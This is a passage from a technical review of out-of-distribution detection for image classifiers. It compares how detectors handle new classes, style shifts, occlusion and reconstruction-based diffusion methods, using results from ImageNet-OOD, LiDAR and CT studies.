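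Testing whether detectors respond to an object's class or its appearance requires images in which only one of the two changes. In most OOD datasets, both change. OpenImage-O, for example, comes from a different source than ImageNet, so its pictures may also differ in framing or subject matter. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to change the class while keeping the style the same.

### New classes in a familiar style

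All 31,807 images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so they share a collection process with the ID photographs. After removing living things and classes that overlapped with the known ones, Yang and colleagues had 5,074 candidate classes. That was too many to compare with each of the 1,000 known classes, so they considered only the 2,874 that share a direct parent with a known class in WordNet. For instance, the hot plate and the food processor qualify because they are kitchen appliances, like the microwave, which is a known class. They picked the final 637 classes from these candidates.

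They also found the most similar ImageNet photograph for each new image, and the pairs they show seem to come from the same kind of source. No selection can keep style perfectly constant, since capacitors and fried eggs appear in different settings from microwaves, but style helps a detector much less here than on most other collections.

Three older collections do the reverse, keeping the class but changing the appearance. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including origami, plush toys and tattoos. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

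### Sketches of known objects rank below new objects

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Besides the scores already described, they used Max-Logit, which is the largest logit, and Max-Cosine, which replaces the logits with cosine similarities. ReAct and ASH-B alter the features before computing a score.

The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent, for separating four kinds of ID image from ImageNet-OOD.

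| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
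| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine scores are below 50% on both renditions and sketches, so they tend to rank a known object in an unusual form as more foreign than a photograph of a new object. Nearest neighbours ranks a sketch as more foreign in about 74% of comparisons with a photograph of a new object. On corrupted photographs, five scores are slightly above 50% and four are below.

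A plausible reason is that these networks learned from photographs and rely partly on texture, colour and shading. A line drawing of an ostrich has little of these, so it may produce weak features and small logits. A photograph of a food processor has surfaces and lighting like those in the training images, and probably triggers many of the features the network uses for other appliances.

The sketches might also rank lower because they differ more from ordinary photographs than the new objects do. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet photograph, using a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided the renditions and the new objects into 100 groups each by this distance and measured how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separated each group from ImageNet.

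At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected renditions more easily than new objects. Yang and colleagues fitted straight lines to AUROC against distance. For the energy score, the fitted AUROC at distance zero was about 86% for renditions and 77% for new objects. For MSP, the two values did not differ significantly. Distance is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the distances were measured by a network, and a network trained on photographs may give distances that are too small for paintings. Lines with different slopes can also differ at distance zero and agree at other distances.

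### A closer view of an ostrich

A much smaller change can also lower the scores. Yang and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. Its MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct scores were each higher than those of 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

They then zoomed in on the bird. The network still recognised an ostrich, with 98% confidence, but the other scores fell much further in the rankings:

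| Score | New-class images that rank below the ostrich after the zoom (%) |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3 |
| Energy | 83.7 |
| ViM | 61.6 |
| ReAct | 61.4 |

With each detector's threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM and ReAct would therefore reject the zoomed ostrich, while MSP and the energy score would accept it. MSP may have fallen less than the energy score because it does not depend on the overall size of the logits. ViM and ReAct also use the features, which can change substantially before the predicted class changes.

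The ostrich example shows that a detector can rate an image as much less likely to be in-distribution while the classifier still labels it correctly and with high confidence. It is a single picture chosen to illustrate the effect, so it does not show how often zooming would cause a false alarm.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Yang and colleagues also applied seven of the scores to five ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has no training distribution, so in their view all images are equally unfamiliar to it, and a sound detector should distinguish any two collections of images only at about chance level, an AUROC of about 50%.

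ImageNet-OOD passed this check, but the collections with covariate shifts did not. The detectors rated severely blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, but severely noisy photographs as more familiar. They also tended to rate renditions as more familiar. Two other types of convolutional network gave similar results, except with ViM on one of them.

The scores can therefore respond to blur and noise without any learning, probably because even random filters react to local contrast. Blur reduces contrast between neighbouring pixels and noise increases it, which could shrink or enlarge the features and logits. A random network also could not separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet, which supports the claim that their images match in style.

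However, the check does not explain the false alarms on renditions. Renditions scored as more familiar than ordinary photographs with untrained networks but less familiar with trained ones, so the reversal must come from training. Requiring an AUROC of exactly 50% is also strict, because almost any function of the pixels will differ somewhat between blurred and sharp images.

### Where the gains of newer scores come from

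Sensitivity to style can make a detector look better as well as worse. On OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside the ImageNet family, Max-Logit, ViM and ASH-B beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 percentage points of AUROC, respectively. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit's advantage shrank to 0.7 points, ViM's disappeared, and ASH-B did 0.3 points worse than MSP. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the scores disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to reject images that resemble textures and ASH-B tended to reject images containing text. These tendencies raise a detector's AUROC on a collection with many such images, whether or not the objects are new.

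The remaining advantage of Max-Logit comes from ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues computed AUROC separately for three pairs of groups:

| Score | Correctly classified ID vs new classes (%) | Misclassified ID vs new classes (%) | Correctly classified vs misclassified ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Max-Logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

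If the classifier labels 76% of ID images correctly, Max-Logit loses about 0.5 points of overall AUROC on those images compared with MSP and gains 1.7 points on the other 24%. Its whole improvement comes from giving higher scores to images that the classifier has mislabelled.

In a made-up example, a photograph of a husky has logits of 12 for each of two similar breeds and much lower logits for every other class. Its MSP is then 50%, and the classifier may well pick the wrong breed. A new object has logits of 8 and 7 for its top two classes, which give an MSP of 73%. MSP therefore ranks the new object as more familiar than the husky, but Max-Logit ranks the husky higher because 12 is greater than 8.

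When a classifier mislabels a husky, accepting the image is correct in new-class detection, because huskies are a known class, but it is an error in failure detection. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined, MSP has a failure-detection AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for Max-Logit. An engineer who chooses Max-Logit for its better new-class detection should therefore expect it to accept more of the classifier's mistakes.

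### When the classifier causes the false alarm

These figures also suggest that misclassified images cause many false alarms. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, go further and call classifier error the most common way OOD detectors fail. They reached this view while developing a method to explain individual rejections.

The method describes an image by a set of concepts, each of which is a direction $c_i$ in the network's feature space. For every patch $p$ of the image, the network computes a feature vector $\phi_p(x)$, and the image's score for concept $i$ is its strongest response in any patch:

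$$v_i(x) = \max_p \left| \phi_p(x)^\top c_i \right|$$

A second network learns to rebuild the original features from the concepts. Choi and colleagues run the detector on the rebuilt features to check how much of its behaviour the concepts capture:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

A value of 1 means that nothing is lost. With a classifier for 50 kinds of animal and photographs of scenes as OOD data, concepts learned for the energy score reached 0.94, while those an earlier method had learned for the classifier alone reached 0.67.

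For each predicted class, Choi and colleagues average the concept scores of the images that the detector correctly accepts, which gives them a profile to compare with rejected images. In one example, the energy score rejected a picture of a horse that the classifier had labelled "collie". This was a false alarm because "horse" is a known class. The horse did not match the most important concepts for accepted collies, which were patches that look like furry dog skin and an oval dog face.

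The horse did not match the profile of ordinary horses either, which had round brown bodies and brown faces. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, such as black-and-white ones. The horse's unusual appearance seems to have caused both the classifier's mistake and the detector's rejection, so more varied training data might correct both. Adjusting only the detector would at best make it accept the horse, which the classifier would still label "collie".

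We can roughly estimate how common such cases are from the results of Yang and colleagues. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP rejects 18% of correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Misclassified photographs score only slightly higher than images of new classes, so MSP probably rejects around 70% of them. If the classifier is right on 76% of ImageNet photographs, then out of every 100, MSP rejects about 14 that were classified correctly and 17 that were misclassified. Slightly more than half of the false alarms would then come from the quarter of photographs that the classifier gets wrong. This agrees with Choi and colleagues for MSP, although correctly classified photographs still produce many false alarms.

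### Habits of the training data

A detector can reject a known object even when the classifier labels it correctly. In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) argue that detectors inherit biases from the training set. If the training data shows sitting birds only in trees, a detector may reject a bird sitting on snow, even though the designer meant the classifier to cover such birds.

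They tested this with photographs of nine everyday classes, such as cups, bananas and umbrellas, from COCO, a large photo collection. They compared these with clear photographs of the same classes from VizWiz, a collection taken by people with impaired vision. A ResNet-18 trained on COCO correctly labelled 74.3% of the COCO test images and 68.1% of the VizWiz images. The four existing detectors they tested, including MSP and Mahalanobis, all tended to score the VizWiz images as less like the training data than the COCO images.

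Because of the small difference in accuracy, a failure detector should reject slightly more of the VizWiz photographs. Kaur and colleagues avoided this complication in a second experiment, in which they trained a small network on handwritten digits. They blended 96.8% of the digits into patches of colour photographs and gave the other 3.2% a plain coloured background. The network was about equally accurate on both styles (90% and 91%), but the existing detectors still rated the digits with the rarer background as more foreign. A rare style can therefore cause false alarms, as a rare class can, even when the classifier has learned to handle that style.

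The same bias also makes detectors accept OOD images that have a familiar background. Kaur and colleagues cite results for a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, with pictures of water or land without any bird as OOD data. Five existing detectors missed between 58% and 77% of these pictures.

As a remedy, Kaur and colleagues use a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a known class or to the background. Their simplest score ignores the background and averages the network's confidence over the set $F$ of remaining pixels:

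$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{j \in F} \max_k \, p_k(j)$$

Here $p_k(j)$ is the probability that pixel $j$ belongs to class $k$. This score missed only 1% of the scenes without birds, and a version of the method no longer rated the clear VizWiz photographs as more foreign than the COCO test images. The new method has an advantage in this comparison, however, because a segmentation network is trained on labels for individual pixels, which show where the object is, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn this from one label per image. The remedy is therefore most practical where pixel labels already exist.

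### Tree trunks in road scenes

Detectors for self-driving cars raise similar false alarms. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a 3D point cloud. A network then assigns each point to a known class, such as road, car or tree trunk. A detector also gives each point an OOD score, which is meant to flag hazards outside the known classes, such as an armchair or a fallen branch on the road.

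Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show forest scenes in which the Max-Logit and RbA scores mark tree trunks as out-of-distribution. They attribute this to dense shapes and cluttered backgrounds, which make object boundaries hard to find. The evidence is pictures, with no count of the trunks.

The segmentation network also had trouble with trunks, scoring 29 out of 100 on a measure that combines recognition and outlining, compared with 90 for vegetation. So these false alarms may partly reflect real uncertainty about the class, as with the horse.

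Li, Xiang and colleagues reduced false alarms with two main changes. They created artificial obstacles for training by raising patches of the road surface into irregular bumps, and they weighted the OOD score according to each class's typical logit pattern. The weighting is meant to correct for the very uneven number of points per class. In another LiDAR dataset, for example, vegetation makes up more than a quarter of all points, while people and bicycles each make up less than 1%.

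Their FPR95 is the share of ID points falsely flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD points. On the validation scenes, it was 68.8% for Max-Logit, 3.0% for their method without the weighting and 1.4% for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training, not the weighting. In the forest pictures, the new method no longer marked the trunks as OOD, but the network still handled them poorly. Its score for recognising and outlining trunks rose only from 29 to 31.

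Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for LiDAR because each scan has so many points. On the test scenes, the full method's false alarm rate was 3.3%. If a scan has 100,000 points and 100 of them belong to an armchair, the detector catches 95 of those and also flags about 3,300 harmless points. A car would have to group the flagged points into objects before it could act on them.

### Whether these rejections are errors

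Kaur and colleagues count the rejection of a recognisable known object as an error. They would define ID inputs by what the classifier is meant to handle rather than by what was in its training set. Engineers work hard to make classifiers handle new backgrounds and styles, and a detector that rejects those inputs cancels the benefit. Kaur and colleagues do count a picture as OOD if it is too blurred, dark or obstructed to label.

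Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue the opposite, that a detector should be able to flag corrupted images. They agree that a classifier that copes with the corruption is usually preferable, but such a classifier can be hard to build, and detecting the corruption may be easier than labeling the image correctly. Many detectors can be added to a trained network without reducing its accuracy. A user may also want to know about a shift even when the label is correct, for example if a picture of a dog is computer-generated.

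The choice of definition greatly changes the results. When Yang and colleagues counted only correctly classified images as ID, MSP's AUROC on renditions and new classes rose from 48.0% to 76.1%. The network had mislabelled many of the renditions that MSP ranked low, so their low ranks were correct under the failure definition. Nearest neighbours improved only from 36.9% to 52.7%, so that score still did not separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

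Some rejections are errors under both the new-class and the failure definitions because the object is known and the classifier labels it correctly. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each score rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
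| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

MSP rejects more than twice as many correctly classified renditions as correctly classified ordinary photographs, and ViM more than three times as many. The classifier's unreliability cannot justify these rejections individually, but it can justify caution towards the whole group. If a network mislabels most of the severely blurred pictures, a user may prefer to check all of them, even though some of the labels are right. That argument is much weaker for the digits with plain backgrounds, on which the network was as accurate as on the rest. A designer can therefore settle part of the disagreement by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the unusual inputs.

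### Whether transformers behave differently

All 13 networks in Yang and colleagues' main comparison are convolutional, and vision transformers may behave differently. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on images of new classes and on images severely corrupted by blur, noise, snow or excessive brightness. The table shows how well each score separated these images from ordinary ImageNet photographs, measured as AUROC in percent.

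| Score | ResNet-50, new classes | ResNet-50, corruptions | Transformer, new classes | Transformer, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.3 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 91.1 | 95.5 | 83.8 |
| ViM | 81.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 72.3 | 75.2 | 97.4 | 83.3 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 72.7 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 95.6 |

With the ResNet-50, every score in the table detects corrupted photographs of known objects more easily than new classes, which fits the findings of Yang and colleagues. With the transformer, four of the five scores detect new classes more easily. The transformer was more accurate than the ResNet-50, labelling 85.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

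The new-class images exaggerate the contrast between the networks. One of the three collections, ImageNet-O, consists of images that had already fooled a ResNet-50, which puts that network at a disadvantage. The collections also differ from ImageNet in style, so some of the transformer's success on them may come from detecting style. The test included no sketches or paintings, but it suggests that a stronger network can reduce the relative sensitivity to covariate shift. The choice of score still matters, since the Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers remained more sensitive to corruption than to new classes on both networks, probably because the early layers respond mainly to local patterns such as edges and noise.

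## Occluded objects and detectors that rebuild the image

A known object can also look unfamiliar when part of it is hidden. For example, a photograph of a dog behind a fence contains less evidence of the dog. Occlusion is a particular problem for detectors based on reconstruction error, which rebuild each image and treat a large difference from the original as a sign that the input is OOD. Researchers adopted these detectors partly because the likelihoods of generative models had proved unreliable.

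### Rebuilding an image step by step

A reconstruction-based detector removes some of the information in an image and has a model trained on ID data restore it. The older detectors use an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a short list of numbers and then expands the list into an image again. Newer ones use diffusion models. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, proceed as follows:

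1. They mix the image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $t$ runs up to 1,000. As it rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0, so less of the image remains.

2. A diffusion model trained only on ID images removes the noise, which gives a rebuilt image $\hat{x}$.
3. They measure the difference between $x_0$ and $\hat{x}$ in two ways: by the squared error between pixels, and by LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate network computes from each image.
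4. They repeat this for 100 noise levels, express each difference in standard deviations from the average for held-out ID images, and average the results. A high average means that the image is probably foreign.

When a model trained on house numbers rebuilt images of house numbers, the results still resembled the originals at noise levels of 500 to 600. Its versions of CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of faces started to differ from the originals at a level of 100 and barely resembled them by 400.

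### How much information to remove

The detector works only if the model receives enough information to rebuild ID images but too little to rebuild others. Researchers call this limit the information bottleneck. The length of the compressed list sets the limit in an autoencoder, and the amount of noise sets it in a diffusion model.

Suppose each input consists of three independent numbers with mean zero, whose variances in the ID data are 100, 25 and 4. A basic autoencoder keeps the first few numbers and replaces the others with zero, so its average squared error is the total variance of the numbers it drops. The table compares ID inputs with two kinds of OOD input, one in which all three variances are 25 and one in which they are all 1.

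| Numbers kept | Error, ID | Error, varied OOD | Error, simple OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 75 | 3 |
| 1 | 29 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder best separates the varied OOD inputs from ID inputs when it keeps two numbers. If it keeps none, it rebuilds ID inputs worse than OOD ones, and if it keeps all three, it copies every input perfectly, so the reconstruction error can't distinguish them. No setting catches the simple OOD inputs, because they vary so little that the autoencoder rebuilds them with hardly any error.

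Real autoencoders behave similarly. When Graham and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 photographs, it rebuilt house numbers so well that its AUROC for detecting them as OOD was only 3.2%. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 99.4%. The researchers found that autoencoders generally do better when the ID images have simpler textures than the OOD images.

The same change to the bottleneck can improve detection on one pair of datasets and worsen it on another. MemAE, an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a bank of stored patterns, was trained on pictures of clothes and detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 56.9%. A version with an extra layer and a larger memory reached 91.5%. But with house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD data, AUROC fell from 98.6% to 89.3% with the larger version.

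A diffusion model does not need a bottleneck fixed in advance, because the same trained model can handle any amount of noise. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the full method of Graham and colleagues detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 37.8% for a similar method that used one noise level and squared error. Most of that gain came from LPIPS, since using 100 noise levels with squared error alone raised AUROC to only 40.2%. But LPIPS was no better than chance at detecting faces (50.5%), while squared error reached 70.3%. A designer therefore has to choose how to compare the images as well as how much information to remove.

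### Shadows, familiar colours and mislabelled ships

In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) rebuild features instead of pixels. They argue that much of the work of restoring pixels goes into content that has little to do with what the image shows. When they tested the method of Graham and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as ID data, it detected house numbers well, but its AUROC was 35.9% for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

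Their own method takes features from five layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, 720 numbers per image in all. It adds noise to these numbers, has a diffusion model remove it, and compares the original features $f^m$ of each layer $m$ with the rebuilt ones $\tilde{f}^m$. The best version uses the average cosine similarity over the $M$ layers:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{f^m \cdot \tilde{f}^m}{\lVert f^m\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{f}^m\rVert}$$

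The bottleneck matters here too. On a scale of 100 noise levels, detection was poor at level 1, where the model rebuilt ID and OOD features equally well. It was best at about levels 3 to 10 and got worse at higher levels because the noise erased the features of both. When Yang, Cheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a plain autoencoder of nearly the same design, average AUROC fell from 99.7% to 81.2% with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and from almost 100% to 41.7% with faces. The autoencoder's layers are wider than its input, so it may have learned to copy its input.

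With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the diffusion version missed an average of 2.5% of OOD images across six datasets, compared with 34.7% for MSP on the same type of network. These figures assume the usual definition of FPR95. Yang, Cheng and colleagues also published a gallery of the remaining errors, sorted into three groups.

The gallery's false alarms are CIFAR-10 images with heavy shadows and little recognisable content. A shadow hides edges and textures, so the network computes unusual features. After adding noise, the diffusion model probably rebuilds these features to be closer to those of more ordinary images, which increases the difference between the original and rebuilt features. At the 95% threshold, the detector rejects about 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but Yang, Cheng and colleagues do not report how many of them are in shadow.

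The second group is accepted OOD images whose categories resemble the known ones, "such as cars and ships". But cars and ships are CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector of new classes is right to accept these images, and the test set is wrong to label them OOD. The third group is OOD images with colours much like those of the ID images. A diffusion model can rebuild familiar colours easily, and the early layers of the feature network still carry information about colour.

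### Why hidden parts cause large errors

Yang, Cheng and colleagues describe shadows, not occlusion, but heavy occlusion should have a similar effect. The visible part of an object often does not determine the hidden part, so a model's reconstruction can be plausible and still differ greatly from the original.

Suppose the detector removes one part of an image, $h$, and the model fills it in by drawing a plausible value $\hat{h}$ that fits the rest, $v$. Let $h$ and $v$ follow a joint normal distribution in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. For a given $v$, the plausible values of $h$ then have variance $1-\rho^2$. The original and the guess are two independent draws from the same distribution, so

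$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\hat{h})^2\big] = 2(1-\rho^2)$$

If the rest of the image shows most of the dog, $\rho$ might be 0.95, which gives an error of about 0.2. If the dog is mostly hidden and $\rho$ is 0.5, the error is 1.5, almost eight times as large. Even a perfect model of the ID data would have this larger error, so better training would not prevent the false alarm.

The covering object can also add to the reconstruction error. If few training images contain fences, the model may rebuild part of a fence as fur, and the detector treats the resulting error as evidence that the dog is out-of-distribution.

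A detector could correct for this by rebuilding the image several times and comparing the rebuilt versions. In the example, two rebuilt versions also differ from each other by $2(1-\rho^2)$ on average. If the original is no farther from the rebuilt versions than they are from each other, the large error reflects missing information and is not a sign of a foreign object. However, the correction would also make the detector more likely to miss a foreign object that is mostly hidden, since almost anything could then be behind the fence.

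### Masking an image or steering it towards a label

Some detectors deliberately hide part of the image. LMD, for example, covers regions and has a diffusion model fill them in. In the comparison by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data was 99.2% for house numbers but only 60.7% for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday objects and animals. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it was 56.8%. This is probably because the model can convincingly continue the shapes and textures in the visible part of a new object.

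Another detector, DiffGuard, uses the classifier's predicted label to guide how it rebuilds the image. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that this aims to make the rebuilt images differ more in meaning from the originals. For example, if the classifier labels a foreign animal a cat, rebuilding it as a cat should change it visibly. The method depends on the classifier labelling ID images correctly. If the classifier mistakes a half-hidden dog for a cat, DiffGuard may give it a cat's face and raise a false alarm. A foreign animal that already looks like a cat needs little change, so the detector may miss it.

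The next table compares DiffGuard with the method of Yang, Cheng and colleagues, who took DiffGuard's figures from the DiffGuard paper. The ID data is CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet contains small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, missed (%) | TinyImageNet, AUROC (%) | TinyImageNet, missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffGuard | 89.9 | 52.7 | 91.9 | 45.5 |
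| Rebuilt features, squared error | 87.5 | 48.9 | 97.7 | 13.4 |
| Rebuilt features, cosine similarity | 85.6 | 53.7 | 99.9 | 0.4 |

Cosine similarity has by far the lowest average miss rate, but its whole advantage comes from TinyImageNet. The method may partly be detecting the source of the images. It misses more than half of the images in CIFAR-100, which has the same source and format as CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has a different source, and it includes several breeds of dog and cat, both of which are CIFAR-10 classes. Unless the test excluded those images, a detector that rejects 99.6% of TinyImageNet must also be rejecting images from known classes.

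The weighting of the layers fits this explanation. The deepest of the five layers supplies 448 of the 720 features, so it accounts for about 62% of the terms in the squared error but only a fifth of the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity therefore gives more weight to the early layers. Resizing an image changes the local patterns these layers respond to, but not what the image shows.

### Foreign photographs that a model rebuilds faithfully

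A model trained on varied photographs can learn to rebuild many things it was not trained on. Fang and colleagues use selected images to illustrate how this undermines detectors that compare the appearance of an image with that of its rebuilt version. A foreign photograph may share local patterns and textures with ImageNet pictures, so an ImageNet model rebuilds it closely. A detailed in-distribution photograph may contain unusual content that the model replaces with something else, and the detector then finds a larger difference for the known object than for the foreign one.

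Yang, Cheng and colleagues measured a case that may have the same cause. They trained their diffusion model on the features of ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Rebuilt features, squared error | Rebuilt features, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 52.2 | 49.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
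| Places365 (scenes) | 53.8 | 51.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 66.8 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| iNaturalist (nature) | 57.9 | 58.3 | 71.9 | 77.9 |

Rebuilding features works much better than MSP or the energy score on three collections and worse on the fourth. Many ImageNet photographs show animals among leaves and grass, so the model has probably learned to rebuild the features of these surroundings. If the iNaturalist selection includes animals as well as plants, some of the apparent misses may also be photographs of known animals, but that would raise the miss rates of the other scores too.

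The squared-error version misses 23.6% on average, less than half as many as MSP, but its weakness on the iNaturalist plants would make it the wrong choice for a wildlife camera. The Diffusion Transformer tested by Li and colleagues, which worked with images instead of classifier features, had the opposite weakness, failing on Textures but not on the iNaturalist plants. Which foreign photographs a model can rebuild seems to depend on whether it rebuilds images or classifier features.

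Fang and colleagues propose DDR, which compares a classifier's responses to the original and rebuilt images. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the two sets of features and compares the two energy scores. They expect an OOD image to give the classifier less evidence for any known class than its rebuilt version does, because the diffusion model moves the image towards the ID data. They report that DDR outperformed earlier detectors on ImageNet, whether or not those detectors used diffusion models.

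DDR ignores differences in appearance that do not affect the classifier, which should reduce false alarms on detailed ID photographs. Occlusion could still cause false alarms. If the diffusion model turns a half-hidden dog into a clearly visible one, the classifier finds more evidence for "dog" in the rebuilt image than in the original, and DDR treats this increase as a sign of an OOD input. DDR also cannot detect a change that leaves the classifier's features the same. For example, if cats are a known class and dogs are not, DDR can miss a dog that is rebuilt as a cat when the classifier confuses the two.

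### When measurements guide the reconstruction

In computed tomography (CT), a detector has to work with incomplete information from the start. A CT scanner sends X-rays through an object from several angles, and software computes an image from the measurements. Using fewer angles reduces the radiation dose, but then many different images fit the same measurements. Take a square of four pixels and measure only the sums of its rows and columns:

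$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All the sums are 1 for both squares, although the squares differ in every pixel. The sums don't determine the pixels, just as the visible part of an occluded object doesn't determine the hidden part. In both cases, a diffusion model trained on ID images can supply a plausible completion.

Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, investigated whether the same model can also detect foreign objects. They simulated scans of handwritten digits using 4 to 18 angles. In each experiment, they trained the model on a single digit and used similar digits as OOD data, such as 3s, 5s and 9s for a model trained on 8s.

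The detector cannot compare the rebuilt image with the true one, because nobody has the true image. It starts from a rough image computed from the measurements $y$, adds noise and has the model rebuild it. It can then calculate what the scanner would have measured if the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ were correct, and compare that with the real measurements:

$$e = d(y, A\hat{x})$$

Here $A$ is the measuring process and $d$ is a measure of difference. In the four-pixel example, $e$ is zero even if the model picks the wrong square.

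If the model rebuilds the digit from the rough image alone, artefacts from the missing angles can distort the result and cause false alarms. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues therefore also used the measurements to guide the rebuilding, and found that $e$ could then detect OOD digits effectively. But informative measurements can also guide the model to rebuild an OOD digit well. For example, a model trained on 8s may produce a good 3 from measurements of a 3, and the detector then accepts the 3 because the difference is small.

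To reduce such misses, they combined the errors with and without steering. The combined score worked better with informative OOD measurements but worse in some other cases. These proof-of-concept tests used images of 28 × 28 pixels, so they do not show how often the failure would occur in medical scans.

Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues also ask whether a detector should reject a foreign object that the system reconstructs almost as well as a familiar one. There is little reason to reject it if the detector is meant to protect image quality, but accepting it is a serious error if the detector is meant to find defects or disease.

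### Detecting new classes by what is missing

Occlusion also affects detectors that do not rebuild the image. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023), Dietterich and Guyer investigated occlusion as a cause of false alarms in ordinary classifiers. They also proposed an explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that scores such as MSP and Max-Logit detect a new class mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, not because the network recognises anything new.

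The hypothesis follows naturally from how a classifier computes its logits. Leaving out a constant, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$$

Suppose four features, for the fur, muzzle, legs and tail, each contribute 3 to the logit for "dog", for a total of 12. If a fence hides the muzzle and legs, the logit falls to 6. With ten classes and logits of 2 for the other nine, MSP falls from above 99.9% to about 86%. A new object that happens to produce the same logits gets the same MSP, Max-Logit and energy scores, so no threshold on any of them can separate the new object from the half-hidden dog.

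The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will accept a picture of a new object if enough familiar features are present, as in the accepted photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The familiar features can also belong to the new object itself. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence.

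*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) presents two experiments in support of the hypothesis. With handwritten digits as ID data, characters from Omniglot were harder to detect than noisy images, which share fewer features with digits. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, resized photographs were harder to detect than cropped ones, because cropping disrupts the overall structure of an image. These results fit the hypothesis but do not test it strictly. A detector that responded to new features would probably also detect noise and cropped photographs more easily, since they contain more that is new.

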